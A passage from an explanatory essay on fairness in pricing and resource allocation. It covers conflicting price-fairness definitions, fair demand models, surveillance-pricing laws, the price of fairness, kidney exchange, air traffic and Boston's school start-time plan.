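| Equal surplus | 55.6, 25.6 | 44%, 57% | 9.8, 9.8 | 27.8, 12.8 | 39.4 | 59.0 |

The seller makes the same number of sales with one price as with two, but to different people. An eighth of the poorer group, with valuations between 30 and 37.5, stop buying, and an eighth of the richer group, with valuations between 37.5 and 50, start. The new buyers value the product at 10 more on average than the buyers they replace, so the gain is an eighth of 10, or 1.25.

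This is an improvement only if a unit of surplus is worth the same whoever gets it. Valuations depend on what people can afford as well as on how much they want or need the product, so such a total tends to favour giving it to the rich. The Nash product of the two groups' surpluses, which leaves out profit, ranks the three plans in the opposite order, with equal surplus at 96.9, no rule at 93.8 and equal prices at 82.4. Cohen and colleagues suggest that price fairness can reflect Rawls's difference principle, but in this example price fairness takes surplus from the worse-off group.

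The suggestion fits better when the disadvantaged group is the one willing to pay more. Cohen and colleagues cite studies finding that Black borrowers paid higher interest on car loans and that a test-preparation company charged Asian American customers more even after controlling for income. People may accept a high price because there are few lenders nearby, they don't know what competitors charge or they can't easily shop around. If the group with valuations up to 100 is in that position, equal prices raise its surplus from 12.5 to 19.5. A regulator therefore needs to know why one group would pay more before it can tell whom an equal-price rule will help.

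### Why the four definitions conflict

No pair of prices can satisfy all four definitions if the groups' average valuations differ. The result resembles the impossibility theorems for classification, though the proof is simpler. A group's average valuation is the sum of three parts:

- the average valuation of non-buyers, multiplied by their share of the group;
- the price, multiplied by the share who buy;
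- the average surplus per person.

For the richer group at a price of 50, this gives 25 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.5 + 12.5 = 50. If the two groups matched on all four definitions, every part of this sum would be the same for both, and their averages would be equal. The averages here are 50 and 30, so the groups can't match on all four.

Even two of the definitions usually cannot be met at once. When valuations are spread evenly from zero upwards, as in the example, only price fairness and no-purchase valuation fairness are compatible, because the average non-buyer's valuation is half the price. If valuations instead follow an exponential distribution, with many low ones and a few very high ones, no two definitions are compatible at any positive price.

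Fairness definitions can also conflict when two groups have the same average valuation. Cohen and colleagues compare a group whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 2 with one whose valuations follow an exponential distribution, both with an average of 1. At a price of about 1.59, roughly a fifth of each group buys, which satisfies price and demand fairness, but the groups still differ on the other two measures. Cohen and colleagues advise companies and regulators to choose one definition to suit the context.

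### When equal prices shut a group out

Suppose valuations in the poorer group run only up to 30. With separate prices, the seller charges the richer group 50 and the poorer group 15, and total welfare is 48.75. The best single price that serves both groups is about 23, which earns a profit of 23.1. The seller earns 25 by charging everyone 50 and selling only to the richer group, so it chooses that price instead. The poorer group loses all its surplus, the richer group gains nothing, the seller's profit falls by 7.5, and total welfare drops to 37.5.

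A looser rule that lets the two prices differ by up to 4 works much better. The seller charges about 26 and 22, and total welfare is 53.4. But if the prices may differ by only 3, the seller would earn 24.6 from serving both groups and 25 from serving the richer group alone, so it prices the poorer group out again.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when there are two groups and valuations are spread evenly upwards from zero. As a rule closes the price gap, total welfare rises until the seller stops selling to the group with lower valuations, and then drops below its starting level. In some cases, including the first example, the seller never drops that group. In their main numerical illustration, the seller does so after the rule has closed only 22% of the gap. A rule slightly stricter than the best one can therefore be very bad, and a regulator who knows the valuations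 only roughly should probably stop well short of the best rule. Even a rule that stops early is worthwhile, because the first steps towards equal prices bring the largest welfare gains for the smallest losses of profit.

In Cohen and colleagues' model, demand fairness never raises total welfare, and surplus fairness always lowers it. They call demand fairness a lose-lose outcome, but that is true only of the totals. Demand fairness changes nothing in the first example, because half of each group already buys. If each unit instead costs the seller 20, the seller prefers prices of 60 and 40, at which 40% of the richer group and 33% of the poorer one buy. To equalise these shares, the seller changes the prices to 62.5 and 37.5. Total welfare then falls from 34 to 33.75, and the two groups' combined surplus falls slightly, but the poorer group's surplus rises from 3.3 to 4.2.

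No-purchase valuation fairness always raises total welfare in the same model, but it can do so while nobody in the poorer group buys anything. Suppose the richer group is four times as large, with valuations up to 100, while the poorer group's run up to 30 and costs are again zero. Under the rule, the seller does best by charging everyone 30, which is too much for anyone in the poorer group. Total welfare still rises by 13%, because the richer group's price falls from 50 to 30. The definition compares the average valuation of non-buyers in each group and ignores how many non-buyers there are.

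Most of these results also held in numerical tests with other kinds of demand. One exception is that making no-purchase valuation fairness stricter doesn't always raise welfare.

### A fair estimate is not a fair price

In practice, a seller has to estimate demand from past sales. A popular fairness test for such estimates in machine learning requires prediction error to be equal across groups. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) shows why this is a poor test for pricing.

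Suppose that sales to the richer group fluctuate more for reasons unrelated to price, so that even a perfect model predicts them less accurately. The only way to equalise the errors is then to predict the poorer group's demand worse. The model can do this by either underestimating or overestimating how sensitive the poorer group is to price, and the two mistakes can produce the same error.

Suppose the estimate of the group's sensitivity in the first example has to be wrong by 20% in either direction. If it is too low, the model treats valuations as running up to 75, so the seller charges 37.5 and the group's surplus falls from 7.5 to 4.2. If it is too high, the model treats valuations as running up to 50, so the price is 25 and the surplus is 10.2. A solver normally returns only one of these answers, without accounting for the effect on customers. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that if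 each answer is equally likely, a small amount of this kind of fairness lowers both expected surplus and expected welfare. Here the average surplus is 7.2, down from 7.5.

A seller can apply a fairness rule to the prices themselves in two ways. It can estimate demand as accurately as possible, then choose the most profitable prices the rule allows. Or it can build the rule into the estimate by considering only demand models whose profit-maximising prices already comply, and choosing the one that best fits past sales.

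If a rule halves the price gap in the first example, from 20 to 10, the first method gives prices of 43.75 and 33.75. The second gives about 42.1 and 32.1, assuming both groups saw similar prices in the past. Both groups pay less under the second method, their combined surplus is 23.2 instead of 21.6, and the seller's profit is less than 0.1 lower. This is because the same error in estimated sensitivity moves a high price further than a low one, so the richer group's price falls a lot and the poorer group's rises only a little.

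Under the same conditions, the result is reversed for demand fairness, and customers do better when the rule applies to the pricing step. Equalising shares usually means raising the price for the group that buys more, which moves prices in the opposite direction.

The second method gives the pricing team a demand model that is deliberately wrong, so anyone who uses the same model to plan stock will get the wrong answer. The method's practical advantage, according to Elmachtoub and colleagues, is that sales staff can keep maximising profit without thinking about fairness. With the first method, the company can change the strength of the rule without retraining the model.

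### Prices for a vaccine

Elmachtoub and colleagues tried the rules on a Swedish survey about vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection spread by ticks. The survey gave each person a randomly chosen price and asked whether they would buy. The final data covered 1,151 unvaccinated people, in two groups with incomes above and below 20,000 kronor. The researchers fitted a demand model using 14 characteristics, such as age, education and the risk of tick bites at work. They then used the model to simulate purchases, so the results describe simulated customers, not real ones.

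| Rule | Where it applies | Change in profit | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction error | Estimate | −0.4% | −8.1% |
| Average price gap cut by 40% | Estimate | −0.7% | +11.4% |
| Average price gap cut by 40% | Prices | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gap in share buying cut by 40% | Estimate | −10.9% | −42.6% |
| Gap in share buying cut by 40% | Prices | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Strictest minimum chance of buying for each person | Estimate | −43.5% | +113.2% |
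| Strictest minimum chance of buying for each person | Prices | −0.9% | +4.3% |

Equalising prediction error hurt customers, as the theory predicted. Cutting the average price gap in the pricing step changed almost nothing, which suggests that tiny adjustments were enough to satisfy the rule. Elmachtoub and colleagues say that applying demand fairness to the prices strictly dominates building it into the estimate. Their claim holds for cuts of up to 80%, but not for complete equality, where the estimate-based version raised surplus by 11% and the price-based version lowered it slightly.

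The last two rows apply maximin to access, since they protect the people least likely to buy. A company would be very unlikely to accept losing 43% of its profit, though a public health agency might pay for it. Caps on the highest price involved a similar trade-off. The strictest cap raised surplus by 56% and reduced profit by 13% when it was part of the estimate. When it applied to the prices, it raised surplus by 33% and reduced profit by 5%.

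Elmachtoub and colleagues also describe earlier work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on the same survey. Kallus and Zhou's 2021 paper, *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, maps the trade-offs between revenue, access and social equity in lending, consumer goods and public services. Access matters for this vaccine because its market price deters many low-income people at risk of the disease. Equal prices would be a poor aim here. In the first example, equal prices cut the share of the poorer group that buys from 50% to 37.5%. If that product were a vaccine, the same number of people would get it, but fewer of them would be poor.

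Sellers can use personal data to offer lower prices to people who couldn't otherwise afford a product, or to charge more to people who have no alternative. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly targeted the use of personal data, not price gaps between groups. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. It requires businesses that use personal data to set prices to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Regulatory Oversight, *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*, 2025). Violations can cost up to $1,000 each (Skadden, *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions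 Weigh Controls*, 2026). A seller that displays the notice can still charge any price, as Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day 2026* points out, so the act resembles none of the four definitions. But it could narrow price gaps if sellers would rather charge one price than display the notice.

The law firm Proskauer (2026) lists exemptions for many insurers and financial institutions, and for ride-hailing companies that use location data only to calculate fares by distance and time. Enforcement began with groceries in January 2026, when the state's attorney general wrote to the delivery company Instacart about reports that shoppers saw different prices for identical products from the same shop (Proskauer, *Your Data, Your Price*, 2026).

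Other places have gone further and banned the practice, which critics call surveillance pricing. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026, according to 6abc Philadelphia's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). The ban covers groceries and applies to data that sellers collect online or through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws and that Seattle's became law in October. On 12 November, New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban. New York's state legislature had passed one in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November, and on 1 December the state's Business Council was urging a veto, according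 to Bolt's *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (2026).

These bans come closest to price fairness, but they restrict what information a seller may use, not how far its prices may differ. A chain that charges more in one neighbourhood than in another can still leave one group paying more on average, even if it uses no personal data.

The Business Council objects that a ban will also reduce personalised discounts. The first example partly supports this, since the poorer group's price rises from 30 to 37.5 when the seller can't tell the groups apart. But the New York City bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as those for students and veterans. If most people in the poorer group were students, the seller could advertise a price of 50 and a student price of 30. Poor people who don't belong to a group that a shop can easily advertise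 a discount for would lose their discounts. A ban seems clearly helpful to shoppers who pay more only because the seller knows they have no good alternative.

It is hard to say how many shoppers are in either position. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation, cited by the council, which found that Target's app showed the same television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park. Many of the companies under suspicion deny the practice, and Smalley notes that public evidence is limited. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

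Some older rules come much closer to pure price fairness. Since 2020 New York State has banned charging different prices for similar products based on gender, and US housing rules forbid different mortgage rates based on race, sex or religion. The Financial Conduct Authority has discussed a partial version, which would cap the difference between what new and long-standing customers pay. Such a cap seems safer than full equality, under which sellers can abruptly abandon a group. Rent limits and caps on insulin costs limit the highest price anyone pays, without comparing groups. Elmachtoub and colleagues treat this as a Rawlsian rule. California's law on common pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, instead addresses competitors using the same software to fix prices.

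None of these rules resembles surplus fairness or no-purchase valuation fairness, because those are harder to check. An inspector can check prices and count buyers, but measuring surplus or the valuations of people who didn't buy requires a model of demand, which a company could dispute for years.

The European Union's rule on insurance is also a form of price fairness. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, with effect from 21 December 2012. De Vos and colleagues add that EU guidelines on insurance require fair access to goods and services, which is closer to demand fairness, though EU law doesn't say how a model must achieve it.

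Insurance differs from the examples above because some customers cost more to serve. Suppose that female drivers claim 400 a year on average and male drivers 600, in equal numbers. A single premium of 500 would cover the claims, but women would pay 100 more than they cost and men 100 less. If some women respond by buying less cover, the average claim rises and so does the premium. An insurer could argue that equal treatment means the same margin over cost, which at zero margin gives premiums of 400 for women and 600 for men. Cohen and colleagues assume both groups cost the same, so in their model equal prices also mean equal margins. The court chose equal prices, which protects people from paying for the average behaviour of their sex but makes the safer group subsidise the other.

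## The cost of fairness and who sets the trade-off

In the storm example, the plan with the largest total reconnects 3,300 homes, and every plan that does more for district C reconnects fewer. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, gave this loss its usual measure:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair plan) / largest possible total.

The Nash solution reconnects 2,200 homes, so its price is 1,100/3,300, or 33%.

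*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), by the same three researchers, added a counterpart called the price of efficiency. It compares the lowest utility in a plan with the highest minimum that any plan could guarantee. In the storm, maximin guarantees every district 600 homes, but the Nash solution gives C only 367, 39% less.

| Plan | Total homes | Homes in the worst-off district | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
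|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 3,300 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Alpha fairness, α = 0.5 | 2,567 | 183 | 22% | 69% |
| Nash (α = 1) | 2,200 | 367 | 33% | 39% |
| Alpha fairness, α = 2 | 1,997 | 482 | 40% | 20% |
| Maximin | 1,800 | 600 | 45% | 0% |

Comparing rules on both prices can reveal a poor one. Capping the range at 1,100 homes gave (12, 12, 1), which has a price of fairness of 24% and a price of efficiency of 83%. Alpha fairness with α = 0.5 has a lower price on both measures. B would still prefer the cap, which gives it 1,200 homes instead of 733, but neither price reflects this.

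### How high the price can go

A manager may want to know the most a rule could cost before adopting it. Bertsimas and colleagues answer this for any problem that meets two conditions. Every party must have the same best case, meaning the most it could get if nobody else mattered. Any mixture of two possible distributions must also be possible, as it is when a crew can divide its hours however it likes. With n parties, the price is then at most

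1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, the Nash rule, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

| Parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, tightest bound | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96% |

A communication network shows why the bounds grow with the number of parties. Ten cables run end to end, and each can carry one unit of data. Ten short connections use one cable each, and nine long connections use all ten. The largest possible total is 10 units, reached when the short connections use all the capacity. Maximin gives each of the 19 connections a tenth of a unit, for a total of 1.9, so the price of fairness is 81%. Each unit sent over a long connection displaces ten units from the short ones. With only two cables, two short connections and one long one, it would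 displace two units, and the price of fairness would be 25%. With more parties, there can be more long connections, and each can displace more data.

Proportional fairness reduces the total by less because it gives less to the parties that use the most resources. On the same ten cables, it gives each short connection about 0.53 and each long one about 0.05. The total is 5.7, which is 43% below the maximum.

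The third column comes from *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023). In the worst case behind the 2011 formula, the utilitarian plan fully serves √n parties. That is possible with four or nine parties but not with ten, where √n is about 3.16. The older proof gets round this by treating the leftover party as needing little of the resource in one part of the calculation and a lot in another. The 2023 paper removes that inconsistency. The correction is largest for two parties and hardly matters for ten.

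The price of fairness in the storm is higher than either formula allows for three parties (18% and 25%) because the best cases are unequal: 3,300 homes in A, 2,200 in B and 1,100 in C. When one party's best case can be three times another's, the 2012 paper bounds the price of proportional fairness among three parties at 44%. The storm would reach exactly 44% if the crew were as slow in B as in C. Cao and colleagues prove that the price peaks when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. If the crew could achieve almost nothing in B and C, the Nash rule would still send it there for two thirds of the shift, and the price would approach 67%.

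Changing the units can reduce the price of fairness to zero. Suppose the company measures each district's utility as a fraction of its best case. One hour then adds 1/11 to any district's utility, so every plan that uses the whole shift has the same total, including (33, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 6). All of these plans now have a price of fairness of zero, although nothing has changed for any household. Economists often rescale utilities this way when they treat them only as records of each party's preferences. Cao and colleagues object that rescaling makes no sense for quantities with a common meaning, such as years of life, minutes of delay or money, and the number of homes with power seems to be another such quantity.

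When a resource comes in indivisible pieces, the price of fairness, meaning the share of total utility lost by choosing the fair allocation, can reach 100% even with two parties. Suppose the decision-maker can either give everything to one party, for a utility of 1, or split it, for a utility of 0.01 each. Maximin picks the split and loses 98% of the total. A coin toss for the whole resource would give each party an expected utility of 0.5 and lose none of the total, although one of them would still get nothing. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, studied two parties who fill a shared budget with indivisible items. If no item takes more than half the budget, the price of fairness is at most the largest item's share of the budget. For example, if no project uses more than a tenth of a fund, fairness between two applicants loses at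 most 10% of the total utility. Breaking big projects into smaller ones may therefore reduce the loss more than changing the fairness rule would.

### Costs in air traffic and kidney exchange

Bertsimas and colleagues calculated the price of fairness from American flight records. When bad weather closes airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rations take-off and landing slots roughly in the order of the original schedule. They studied four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports. They defined each airline's utility as the minutes of delay it would save compared with the FAA's method, counting each minute of delay in the air as one and a half minutes on the ground.

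On 13 May 2005 the four airlines had 46,821 minutes of delay between them. The utilitarian plan would have saved 4,230 minutes, with 2,250 going to one airline and none to another. Maximin would have saved each airline about 968 minutes, or 3,870 in all. That total is 8.5% less than under the utilitarian plan, and this percentage loss is the price of fairness. For four equal parties, the price of maximin fairness can be as high as 36%.

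The researchers then weighted each flight's delay by its number of passengers. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many people per flight, and the utilitarian plan gave those two the entire saving. The price of maximin rose to 31% for the same day and the same aircraft. When the airlines' best cases are that unequal, the bound on the price is 53%, so a real problem can come much closer to the worst case than this one did in the first calculation.

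The 8.5% is also a share of the savings alone. The 360 minutes that maximin gives up are less than 1% of that day's total delay. More importantly, the 4,230 minutes were not being saved in practice. In 2012 the FAA had not adopted any of the delay-minimising proposals, and the researchers thought a principal reason was that none of them dealt with how to split the gains among the airlines. If airlines will accept the equal split but would block the efficient plan, only the fair plan saves any time, and it saves 3,870 minutes.

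Kidney exchanges have a much wider gap between the typical and worst-case losses from fairness. Highly sensitised patients, whose blood is likely to react against most donors' organs, have a median wait about three times as long as other patients'. A plan that maximises transplants tends to pass over them. An earlier result showed that, in a standard random model of a large exchange, giving these patients priority reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) proves that this loss gets no larger when the exchange also includes donors who have no patient of their own and can start a chain of transplants. With more than one such donor for every eight patient–donor pairs, the loss is zero.

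Real exchanges have far fewer compatible matches than the model. Suppose a donor could either start a chain of ten transplants for easily matched patients or give a kidney to one sensitised patient, which would end the chain. A rule that always puts sensitised patients first chooses the single transplant, a loss of 90%, and the loss approaches 100% as the alternative chain gets longer. Giving sensitised patients extra weight causes the same problem if the weight is large enough. McElfresh and Dickerson's rule favours sensitised patients only until the loss reaches a limit that policymakers set, and on data from a large exchange it avoided the extreme losses of the older rules. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) instead required fairness across a protected characteristic and found a relatively low loss of efficiency in simulation.

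Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, explain why the price of fairness is often small in large markets. Suppose 1,000 people each receive one of 1,000 items, and each person's utility for each item is a random number between 0 and 1. With so many items, nearly everyone can have one they like a lot. Under maximin, even the worst-off person gets about 0.993. Nobody can get more than 1, so the price is under 1%. Glazner and Leshem prove that the price shrinks towards zero as the market grows, for a broad class of utility distributions without too many extreme values.

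Their result depends on each utility being drawn independently from the same distribution. The storm example violates this assumption because C is slow to repair whichever crew goes there, and the kidney exchange violates it because a sensitised patient is a poor match for almost every donor. Fairness reduces total utility only slightly when people want different things, but much more when some people are consistently harder to help. Unfortunately, most complaints about fairness come from the second case.

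### A price compared with what?

The term "price of fairness" treats the utilitarian plan as the default and fairness as an added cost. The price of efficiency takes the fair plan as the starting point instead. A company that moves from (6, 6, 6) to (33, 0, 0) reconnects 1,500 more homes in total, but 600 fewer in each of B and C. Neither starting point is neutral, so a company that reports only the price of fairness has already favoured one side of the argument.

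A more practical objection is that both prices compare plans on the Pareto frontier, where no one can gain unless someone else loses, and few organisations operate there. Suppose that poor scheduling wastes three and a half of the crew's 11 hours, and the company actually reconnects 1,800 homes in A and 100 each in B and C. The calculated price of fairness is 33%, but moving to the Nash solution would raise the company's total by 10%, from 2,000 to 2,200. However, 700 fewer homes would be reconnected in A.

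American discrimination law relies on the same possibility. Under the employment statute, as Congress amended it in 1991, a worker can show that an employment practice, such as a hiring test, falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative. Federal regulators no longer read the lending statute this way, but the employment statute includes the provision explicitly.

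The search is hard. A company can train thousands of models on the same data, and many will be about equally accurate but treat groups differently, so failing to find a better one proves little. De Vos and colleagues found a few models that were both fairer and more accurate than their starting point, and a cheaper alternative was also found for Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements. Wilms and Heitz point out that most methods trace a frontier within only one family of models, so they can't establish that no better alternative exists outside it. They also describe a test by other researchers that estimates what a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can be expected to achieve. An outsider can run this test with only a small sample of the training data.

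Wilms and Heitz's own frontier covers every possible decision rule, so an employer on it has a strong defence. It is much less clear what should happen when a fairer alternative would slightly reduce the employer's profit. The court then has to decide how much disparity is justified to avoid a given loss of profit, which is the question the price of fairness was supposed to help answer.

### What alpha and delta ask

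Someone has to choose the point on the frontier, usually by setting a parameter. Alpha is the harder one to explain. In the storm, moving an hour from A to C loses three homes for each one gained. The company accepts that exchange only if A is at least nine times as well off as C at α = 0.5, three times at α = 1 and 1.7 times at α = 2. A manager with no opinion about whether alpha should be 1 or 2 can still reasonably have one about how much better off A should be before the company makes the exchange.

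Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing alpha from the worst-case bounds instead. A manager might decide to be as fair as possible while never losing more than 20% of the total, or might choose the value at which the two bounds are equal, which is about 2 for four parties. They advise against values between 2 and pure maximin, since moving from 2 to maximin loses little extra efficiency, and against values between 0 and 0.5. For the 20% limit they suggest an alpha of about 1, but by their own formula an alpha of 1 can reduce the total for four parties by 25%, and guaranteeing the limit requires an alpha of about 0.6.

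They defend setting alpha this way because it can be done before anyone knows who will gain. If the FAA chose alpha by testing it on past storms, each airline would argue for the storms that suited it. This is a good reason when four large companies have a long-running relationship, but you can't tell from a limit on the total loss what anyone gets in return.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (Li, Motoki and Zhang, 2024) includes an example that shows how much the choice of fairness rule can matter. Two users buy electricity together, and the price both pay rises with the total they buy. Each user's surplus is what the electricity is worth to them minus what they pay. Maximising total surplus gives them 0.28 and 3.38. The Nash rule gives them 0.67 and 2.56, at a price of fairness of 12%. Maximin gives each of them 0.98, at a price of fairness of 47%. Moving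 from the Nash rule to maximin therefore gains the first user 0.31 and loses the second 1.59, or about five units lost for every one gained. Most people would find it easier to judge that exchange than to choose between α = 1 (Nash) and α = infinity (maximin).

Chen and Hooker describe delta, the parameter of the threshold rules, as the gap within which a party is disadvantaged enough to deserve priority. A health service can ask its clinicians how many years of healthy life a patient must be behind the better-off to deserve priority, and they can argue about the answer. In McElfresh and Dickerson's rule, delta is also proportional to the largest loss of efficiency the rule can cause, which makes it useful to a budget holder.

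A parameter that is easy to understand can still have effects that are hard to foresee. A committee that settled on a delta of 14 for the storm after a sensible discussion might be dismayed to find that C gets nothing, when a delta of 16 would have given it 600 homes. It is safer to compute the plans for a range of values first and let the committee choose among them.

### Asking the people affected

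A survey can estimate alpha by asking people which exchanges they would accept. Suppose one district has twice as many reconnected homes as another, and a respondent thinks it should give up at most two of them for each home the worse-off district gains. The implied alpha is 1. In general, alpha is the logarithm of the largest acceptable loss per unit gained, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two parties' amounts. If the same respondent would accept a loss of at most five when one district has ten times as many, the implied alpha is about 0.7. Both answers are reasonable, but no single alpha fits both, and averaging such answers may produce a number that matches nobody's view.

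Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019) tried a fuller kind of participation in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with a non-profit that sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to groups such as food pantries. Sending each donation to the nearest pantry saves the volunteers' time, while sending it to the neediest one may mean a long drive. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance and local poverty, and said which should get the donation. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

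Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers report that the process improved both perceived fairness and how food was distributed. It also revealed inconsistencies in the decisions staff had been making by hand, which choosing a value of alpha would not do.

Combining the models, however, brings back an old problem. *WeBuildAI* used the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose five people rank three pantries. Three rank Northside first, Eastside second and Hilltop third, and two rank Eastside first, Hilltop second and Northside third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, Eastside wins by 7 points to Northside's 6. If Hilltop closes for the day, Northside beats Eastside by 3 to 2, so Hilltop's presence determines who gets the food even though nobody ranked it first. In its defence,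 the Borda count takes account of how far down a list each person puts an option, and every alternative voting rule has some awkward property of its own.

Other problems arise before anyone votes, because the organisers choose which features people can weigh, which groups take part and how much each group's vote counts. A food pantry that has never received a donation may not be on the list of recipients. Someone who accepts the general principle may still object to its result when they learn that their own pantry has lost its regular delivery.

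### Boston's school start times

Boston had that last problem on a much larger scale. In 2017 the city's school district was spending about a tenth of its budget on transport and asked outside researchers for help. Start times were a large part of the problem. Two schools that each need ten buses require twenty if they start together, but can share the same ten if they start far enough apart. A cheap timetable therefore requires some schools to start early and others late, which leaves some with times that nobody wants.

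Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the resulting model in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*. They first designed new routes for the existing start times. They generated several sets of routes for each school, then chose the combination that let buses move most efficiently between schools. The district adopted these routes, removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year.

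The second model assigned a start time to each school. Planning full bus routes for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated a transport cost for each pair of schools at each pair of start times. The model minimised the sum of these costs and penalties for missing the district's other goals. The computer improved the timetable step by step, keeping changes that reduced the total. Changing the weights on the goals could produce different timetables, which in principle let the district see what it would be giving up for each one.

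Several of those goals concerned health and fairness. Medical evidence suggests that very early starts harm teenagers, so the district wanted high schools to begin after 8 am. It also wanted young children to finish before 4 pm and schools serving better-off and white families to stop getting a disproportionate share of the desirable start times. In early December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy, the first reform of start times in 30 years. The district expected the new timetable to save millions more dollars a year, which it could spend in classrooms.

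The district then published the actual start times. Most schools would have changed, and some elementary schools would have moved from about 9:30 to 7:15. Parents packed public meetings and signed petitions. Many asked who would look after a six-year-old whose school day ended in the early afternoon. Parents with fixed shifts and no money for childcare could have lost their jobs, so some people attacked the plan as unfair to the families it was meant to help. The superintendent withdrew it on 22 December, about two weeks after the vote.

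Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote a *Boston Globe* article titled *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked*. On this view, officials had chosen the priorities and the algorithm had applied them, so the public should have been consulted when the priorities were being set. Defenders of the plan added that the old timetable was also unfair, but had been in place long enough for the families who benefited from it to regard it as normal.

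This defence is right about who was responsible, but it understates the model's shortcomings. Moving a young child's school start by more than two hours burdens the family, whether or not 7:15 is a good time in general. The model could have included that burden, for example by limiting how much any school's start time could change in one year. Such a limit would have reduced the savings and delayed the benefit to teenagers, and the district could have published several timetables showing by how much. Instead, parents saw a principle that was hard to oppose, followed by a single timetable that they could only accept or fight.

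The old timetable was far from the trade-off frontier, since the district could have had both cheaper buses and healthier school hours. The people who would have gained from the change were spread across the city, and most did not turn out to support it. They included teenagers who still started school before 8 am after the district withdrew the plan.

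## What the model counts as a benefit

Boston's model had no separate penalty for moving a young child's school day by two hours. A fairness formula uses only the quantities the modeller puts into it. So far, every formula in the storm example has used the number of homes reconnected, but the power company could have chosen a different quantity.

Suppose 6,000 homes have lost power in A, 4,000 in B and 2,000 in C, and the company defines a district's utility as the share of those homes that the crew reconnects. One crew-hour reconnects 300 homes in A, 200 in B or 100 in C, which is 5% of each district's outage. Maximin therefore gives every district three hours and forty minutes, which reconnects 18% of its homes without power. In hundreds of homes, the result is (11, 7.3, 3.7), compared with (6, 6, 6) when utility was the number of homes reconnected. C drops from 600 reconnected homes to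 367, although the rule still makes the worst-off district as well off as possible.

There is a good case for each unit. Under (6, 6, 6), a household without power has a 10% chance of reconnection in A and a 30% chance in C. Under the plan based on shares, the chance is 18% everywhere. But repairs are slowest in C, and counting shares removes the extra crew time that made up for this.

The company also has to choose whether to measure what each district gains from the repairs or the district's position afterwards. Suppose A has 20,000 homes in total, B has 8,000 and C has 2,500, so after the storm 70% of homes in A still have power, 50% in B and 20% in C. The table shows the maximin plan for four ways of measuring a district's position.

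| What the company measures | A, B, C (hundreds of homes reconnected) | Total homes |
|---|---|---|
| Homes reconnected | 6, 6, 6 | 1,800 |
| Share of dark homes reconnected | 11, 7.3, 3.7 | 2,200 |
| Homes still dark (fewer is better) | 25.2, 5.2, 0 | 3,040 |
| Share of all homes that have power | 0, 4.3, 8.8 | 1,315 |

A company that says only that it puts the worst-off district first could be following any of these plans. If it measures the number of homes without power, C gets no help, because A and B have more of them. If it measures the share of all homes with power, most of the shift goes to C. The last measure best suits anyone worried about a whole district losing power at once.

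Nash's rule gives (11, 7.3, 3.7) in either unit, because rescaling a party's utility does not change the result, but it does depend on the starting point. If the company multiplies the numbers of homes with power, including those that never lost it, the best plan assigns all 11 hours to C.

The time horizon can change a decision in the same way. Suppose a temporary cable in A would reconnect 300 homes for one day, and a permanent repair in B would take the same time but reconnect only 200. A model that counts homes with power at the end of the shift selects the cable. Over a week, the cable gives 300 home-days of power and the repair gives 1,400.

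### Cost as a stand-in for need

The quantity that matters is often hard to measure, so the modeller uses a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and should rise and fall with it. A power company may count calls to its fault line instead of homes without power, and an advertising platform may count the times an advertisement appears instead of the people who see it.

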